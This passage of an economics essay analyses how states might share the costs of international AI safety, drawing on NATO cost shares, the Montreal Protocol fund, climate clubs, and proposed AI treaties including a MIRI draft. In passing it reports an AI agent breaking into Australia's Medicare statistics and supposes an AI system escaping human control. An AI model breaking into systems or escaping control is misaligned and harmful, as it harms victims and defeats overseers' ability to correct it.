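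Inequality can also help if it is extreme enough. Zeckhauser argues that NATO lasted because the United States was important enough to provide much of the defence itself. He contrasts this with problems of "denial", his term for tasks that require restraint. Even if the United States and China had cut their emissions to zero, the other countries would have kept adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere.

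AI falls somewhere in between. It requires restraint, but two governments could at present hold back most of the developers that matter, so they would not need to persuade dozens of others first. The motive may be weaker than it was in NATO, however, because the United States wanted the defence for itself, while a frontier state may value the profit from its models more than the safety it would gain by giving them up.

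### Which states are most exposed to AI?

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish countries that develop advanced AI from those that mainly use it. The second group includes countries in very different positions.

| State | Gain from fast development | Control over the danger | Ability to defend itself | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | Largest | Can restrain developers | Strongest, with early access to models | High |
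| Rich states with strong testing institutes, such as Britain | Mainly as users | Can test models if given access | Fairly strong | High |
| Other rich user states, such as Australia | Mainly as users | Can regulate use at home | Mixed | High |
| Poor user states | Uncertain | Almost none | Weakest | Low |

A country can be exposed to an AI system it does not use, as Australia found when an AI agent broke into Medicare's statistics. Rich countries can be more exposed than poor ones to some dangers, such as cyberattacks, because they run their banks, hospitals and power stations by computer and so give attackers more targets. A poor country may have fewer such targets but take much longer to recover, and it may have few laboratories and doctors to cope with a new disease.

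Exposed states won't necessarily ask for restraint. Blomquist and colleagues report a worry that safety requirements could slow growth in developing countries, which had similar fears about limits on emissions. If each of the six states in the example gained 12 from cheaper services because the frontier state moved fast, each would accept an expected loss of 10 and want the frontier state to continue.

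Rich states can also protect themselves instead of joining a common effort. The University of Warwick's *International study highlights the costs of allowing the wealthy to opt out* describes a game played in 34 countries by groups of two rich and two poor students. Over ten rounds, the students could pay towards protection for the whole group or buy it only for themselves. Of the rich students, 62 per cent bought private protection, compared with 32 per cent of the poor. The odds of losing everything were more than five times as high for the poor students as for the rich.

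For AI, private protection might mean better network security or a national stock of vaccines. This spending is sensible, and some of it also helps neighbours, since a well-defended bank is less likely to pass on an attack. But suppose it cut each of the six states' expected loss from 10 to 4. All six would then have to pay to buy restraint for 21, and a single refusal would end the deal. Restraint would also be worth less, saving only 54 at a cost of 50.

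### Relying on another state's rescue or tests

A state may also neglect its own defences because it expects others to help bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

Suppose one of the six could spend 3 on better defences and cut its expected loss from 10 to 4. Without help it would do so, because it would avoid 6 in losses. Now suppose it expects a richer partner to cover 60 per cent of any damage. The exposed state's own expected loss is then 4 without the defences and 1.6 with them. Spending 3 would save it only 2.4, so it does not build them. The partner can then expect to pay 6 instead of 2.4.

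The partner could threaten to help only states that had protected themselves, but it might not follow through if an attack on a neighbour's hospitals or banks could spread. It would do better to pay part of the cost of 3 in advance. Any contribution above 0.6 would change the exposed state's decision and save the partner 3.6.

Relying on another state's tests carries a different risk, which is that they may not cover the dangers that most worry the country relying on them. The American testing scheme focuses on cybersecurity, so a country more worried about biological weapons may learn little from it. If the results are secret, the country cannot find out what the testers left out. Reliance is more reasonable when the testing institute publishes its methods and someone in the relying country can understand them.

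Moral hazard can affect frontier states too. If a government expects foreign institutes to find faults in its companies' models, and foreign banks and hospitals to repair their own systems in time, it has less reason to insist on careful testing. Exposed states could therefore pay for defences that make the frontier state less careful, although they are still better off with those defences than without them.

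### Would loss of control harm every state alike?

These differences might not matter in the worst accidents. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the loss of human control over decisions would affect all of humanity "regardless of individual circumstances or contributions". If nobody could stop an AI system, wealth and strong defenses would give a state little protection. A frontier government would then have as much to lose as any other, and self-interest alone might make it hold back.

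Equal harm brings the states' interests together only when the disaster is fairly likely. Suppose each of the seven states would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and the frontier state still gains 50 by moving fast. It would hold back if it put the chance of disaster above 5 per cent. The other six gain nothing from speed, so they would want restraint however small the chance. At 2 per cent, the frontier state would expect to lose 20 and would carry on, although the other six would together expect to lose 120. Even above 5 per cent, the frontier state might carry on if it thought a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

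Less extreme accidents are also likely to harm some states more than others. If a system escaped control but people eventually contained it, states that could quickly disconnect their networks and restore their records would lose less. The break-ins of 2026, for example, harmed only particular victims. A government preparing for such accidents has good reason to assume that some states are more exposed than others, even if it believes that a much worse accident would harm everyone.

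Equal payments would not be fair even if every state faced the same danger, because only the frontier state would receive the 50 and only it could hold its developers back.

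## Which arrangements have made states pay their share?

Governments that can't agree on what is fair have sometimes agreed on a rule that made it in their interest to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended one such rule, which divides the cost of every extra unit of defence among the allies.

### Fixed shares of every added cost

By the 1960s, NATO members were splitting the cost of supply depots, pipelines and other common installations by negotiated percentages. Each country paid its percentage of the cost of every installation they agreed to add. A country with a 10 per cent share got the use of a whole pipeline for a tenth of its price, but still paid the full price of any battalion it raised.

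The table shows what five members contributed in 1960, as shares of the totals for the 14 members in Olson and Zeckhauser's figures.

| Member | National income | Military budgets | Common installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0% | 74.2% | 37.0% |
| Canada | 4.3% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Across all 14 members, the rank correlation between national income and the percentage of it spent on installations was −.538. Smaller members therefore tended to spend a larger share of their income on installations, the reverse of the pattern for military forces.

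Private benefits may explain part of this. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that the installations were all in continental Europe, earned foreign currency for the host countries and eventually became their property. A small ally could also buy some prestige cheaply because the total cost was low. But Canada hosted none of the installations and still paid more than its share of the members' income, so hosting can't be the whole explanation.

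The two states with incomes of 200 and 150 could use the same rule. If they divide every cost in proportion to income, both want the ideal 175 units, but the smaller state still does slightly better by free-riding. If they pay 105 and 70 instead, the larger state scores about 129 and the smaller one 118, both better than under free-riding.

Under that split, the larger state pays 60 per cent of every cost, so it would prefer to stop at 167 units, while the smaller state would prefer about 188. They would have to bargain over the total, but both would be better off at 167 than under free-riding.

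The economist Thomas Schelling suggested fixing each ally's share of the alliance's military spending and leaving the total open. That would be much harder than sharing the cost of a pipeline, because the allies would first have to agree on which forces served everyone. Otherwise, Portugal could have asked its allies to pay most of the cost of a battalion it meant to send to Angola.

For AI safety, the rule suits research, test design and the public repository planned in Paris, because governments can split the costs. In the earlier example, a leading state received half of the total benefit and five other states received a tenth each. The leading state paid for three research teams, although six would have been best for the group. If all six states split the cost of every team in proportion to their benefits, each would want six teams. But each of the other five would still be better off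 free-riding on the first three teams, because sharing the cost of six would mean paying 36 for an extra benefit of 25.

The states could solve this by sharing only the cost of additional teams. The leading state would pay for three teams alone, as it would have done anyway, and all six states would divide the cost of the next three. Each smaller state would then pay 18 for a benefit of 25, and the leading state would pay another 90 for a benefit of 125.

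Even when states' shares are fixed, someone has to collect the money. The UN has fixed shares, yet its largest contributor owes it billions of dollars. Fixed shares also do little to encourage restraint, because a decision not to train an AI model doesn't create an expense that governments can divide.

### Paying reluctant members

Governments can sometimes work out what restraint costs a country and reimburse that country. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries used relatively little of these chemicals, but their use was likely to grow as more people bought refrigerators, and that growth could have undone much of the rich countries' effort. Since 1991 rich countries have therefore paid into a fund that helps developing countries switch to other chemicals.

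The Multilateral Fund had a budget of 160 million dollars for its first three years, and between 450 and 573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. The budget for 2024–2026 is 965 million, but that overstates how much more states are giving. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, about 429 million was to come from the previous period's contributions and other sources. New contributions are 175.2 million a year, or about 526 million over the three years.

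A panel of experts estimates how much money developing countries need to comply, and the members then negotiate the budget. This makes it harder for a government to demand more by exaggerating its costs. But the experts can only give a range, which in July 2026 was 1.2 to 1.7 billion dollars for 2027–2029, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. Kaur, in *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund*, calls the Multilateral Fund a primary reason for the treaty's success. Kaur works for an environmental group that campaigns on these issues, but countries have in fact stopped making nearly all the chemicals that the original agreement covered.

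They have not complied perfectly. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every member should have stopped making by 2010, were rising again. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to end production. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could detect this cheating by sampling the air in other countries, but an AI training run leaves no such trace.

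Contributors can also fail to pay. The treaty has a separate fund for its administration, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat assumed in its forecasts for the end of 2026 that members would pay 70 to 80 per cent of their contributions to it.

A fund like the Multilateral Fund could help poor countries with AI safety. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) reports that the fund approved 286 projects that year, covering 101 countries, for 138 million dollars. AI projects could set up incident reporting, improve hospital networks' defences or train people to test models. New contributions of 175 million dollars a year would be roughly twice what Britain spends on its AI institute.

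A fund of that size could do little to restrain a frontier state. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, and people could still buy refrigerators. A developer that stops training a model may have nothing comparable to sell, and its government would want compensation for the lost lead as well as the lost sales.

### Penalties for staying out

A group can also make staying out more expensive. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members of a club adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply even to goods that had caused no emissions, because its purpose was to make countries join.

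Suppose joining costs a state 10 and brings it only 4 in benefits, a net loss of 6. If it sells goods worth 300 to the members and bears the whole of a 3 per cent tariff, staying out costs it 9, so it joins. If it sells them goods worth only 100, the tariff costs it 3 and it stays out. The tariff therefore induces a state to join only if the members buy enough of its exports.

Nordhaus modelled the choices of 15 regions and found that, without a tariff, no club that did much to cut emissions held together. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At 100 dollars a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff did not secure wide participation. States may therefore need to face a larger penalty before they accept a more expensive commitment.

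The threat of a tariff is more believable than the American threat to cut off aid over embargo breaches, because a tariff raises revenue for the members that impose it. But outsiders may retaliate with their own tariffs, and Nordhaus wanted trade law changed to prevent this.

The Montreal Protocol has a narrower penalty. Members agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and to stop importing certain products that contained them. A manufacturer therefore couldn't avoid the restrictions by moving to a non-member and selling its refrigerators back to members. Members could exempt a country that stayed out of the treaty but followed its rules.

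We can't easily separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the fund, because a developing country that joined both avoided the penalty and qualified for money. The United States also had strong reasons of its own to act, since it expected the treaty to prevent many skin cancers among Americans. The treaty therefore depended less on these two arrangements than it would have if a leading state had preferred not to act.

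*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. This could work on a developer that wants to sell to foreign banks or hospitals, but it would do much less about a model that an army uses at home or one that people can download. A country might also hurt itself by refusing the best available models, especially if it has no developers of its own.

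### Promises that wait for others

A state that joins a treaty early may bear costs without benefit if the others stay out. The Montreal Protocol reduced that risk by taking effect only after at least 11 countries had joined and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Barrett has studied why treaties often achieve less than this one did. States can refuse to join or later withdraw, so a treaty has to make membership worthwhile for each of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing.

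Suppose each of ten identical states loses 10 by holding back, and each state's restraint brings a benefit of 3 to every state, including itself. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 20. Three states would not hold back by themselves, since each would lose 10 and receive only 9, but four would, since each would receive 12.

None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop paying. But a fifth state would have no reason to join. It already receives 12 without paying, and as a member it would receive 15 and pay 10. The treaty therefore has only four members, and the other six states free-ride.

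Now suppose each state's restraint brings every state a benefit of only 1.1. The treaty is then worth having only if all ten join, so none has a reason to leave, but each gains only 1. Barrett argues more generally that self-enforcing treaties tend to be either narrow, with a few members doing a great deal, or shallow, with many members achieving little more than they would have without a treaty.

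In the first case, the states could agree that the treaty will take effect only if all ten join. If every state believes this, none can free-ride, because a state that refused would lose its gain of 20. But if one refused anyway, the other nine would each gain 17 by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the condition. The tenth state could foresee this and refuse in the hope of receiving 27 without contributing.

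The condition is more believable when one state's absence could ruin the effort. The United States and China, for example, would each have good reason to pause AI development only if the other did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries could restrain them too.

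Each government would also need to know that the other was keeping its promise. Gan models a pause by a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it had learned much of what it knew from the leader. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly resumed development could catch up in less than six months.

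The leader would then have less time to respond, so the two countries would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain cooperation after about 19 months. The limit is about 25 months if both countries also do verified safety research, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain an agreement at all.

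These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but a pause that governments can enforce at first may become harder to enforce later. The technology for checking compliance is also unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that most of the methods it examines are not yet mature.

### What would a frontier state lose by staying out?

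Several proposals for AI safety use parts of these arrangements. Some of them say little about who would pay.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who checks | What a frontier state loses by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | No rule for sharing costs | National AI institutes and accredited auditors | No stated penalty |
| Certification | Exporters and customers, through lost trade | An international organisation | Sales of AI products to certified states |
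| Benefit sharing | Mainly those that supply the technology or money | Depends on the treaty | Perhaps a larger foreign market |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China at first | Their inspectors and a joint technical body | Access to chips and members' markets |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. It would require audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and governments would have to pause development if AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. This should make joining easier for a government that sees little danger, because it would expect few pauses.

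But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may get the necessary access only to models developed in its own country. Other countries would then have to trust an American institute to order a pause in the United States. CoCom's members faced the same difficulty when Japan denied the Toshiba sales. The proposal needs the United States and China as members, but Scholefield and colleagues don't say how to share the cost of testing or how to make either country join.

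Scholefield and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, under which an international organisation would certify states that met AI safety standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Governments would have a reason to enforce these restrictions, because a state that didn't could lose access to other members' markets. As in Nordhaus's club, however, the first few members might have too small a market to influence a frontier state.

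Benefit sharing offers states access to AI technology or resources in return for joining an agreement. Members can withhold these benefits from outsiders, so they are a better reward than safety, which every country enjoys whether or not it joins. Scholefield and colleagues report that such an offer could attract states without leading developers, and perhaps also frontier states that want more foreign customers. But the offer gives a frontier state little reason to accept limits if that state can sell the same services without joining. Members would also need to avoid sharing a model so capable that it created the danger they wanted to prevent.

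The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, has the most detailed plan. Its draft, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which some existing models exceed. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

An executive council would set the budget, and only its members would pay for it. The United States and China would be the first two members and would have to agree on their shares. Either could block the budget, and the draft has no automatic way to settle a dispute over the cost. But it assigns the common expenses to the countries with the most advanced AI industries instead of relying on others to volunteer.

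MIRI notes that members would also have to monitor countries outside the agreement, and that this cost could discourage states from joining early. Suppose there are 20 states, and monitoring each one outside the agreement costs 1 unit a year. Two members splitting the cost of monitoring the other 18 would pay 9 units each, while ten members splitting the cost of monitoring the other ten would pay 1 unit each. Every state would therefore prefer to join after the others.

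MIRI suggests that the founding members, including the United States and China, do most of this early work and that wealthier members help poorer ones with the costs. Requiring ten states to join before monitoring begins could also avoid the highest payments, but it would leave outsiders unwatched until then.

The draft has severe penalties for states that stay out. Members would deny them AI chips and the machines that make them, and could impose sanctions. If an outsider still tried to build a prohibited system, members might disable its computers. These penalties could persuade most countries to join if the two frontier states imposed them together, but they would be much less effective if one of those states refused to join. The United States has most of the companies that design AI chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, depends on American support for its security.

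A frontier state mainly stands to lose the other frontier state's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that the threat of a future race can give competing firms a reason to go slowly now. The same threat could work between governments, but a government with a large lead may expect to win the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning could gain from an equal agreement, depending on the value of victory and the risk of disaster.

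Suppose an equal agreement is worth 100 to the leader, winning the race is worth 150, and losing it or causing a disaster is worth nothing. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, racing is worth 96 on average, so it joins the agreement. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, racing is worth 108 and it stays out, unless the follower offers concessions worth more than 8. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the follower would have to offer almost 19, so the leader again has a reason to play down the danger.
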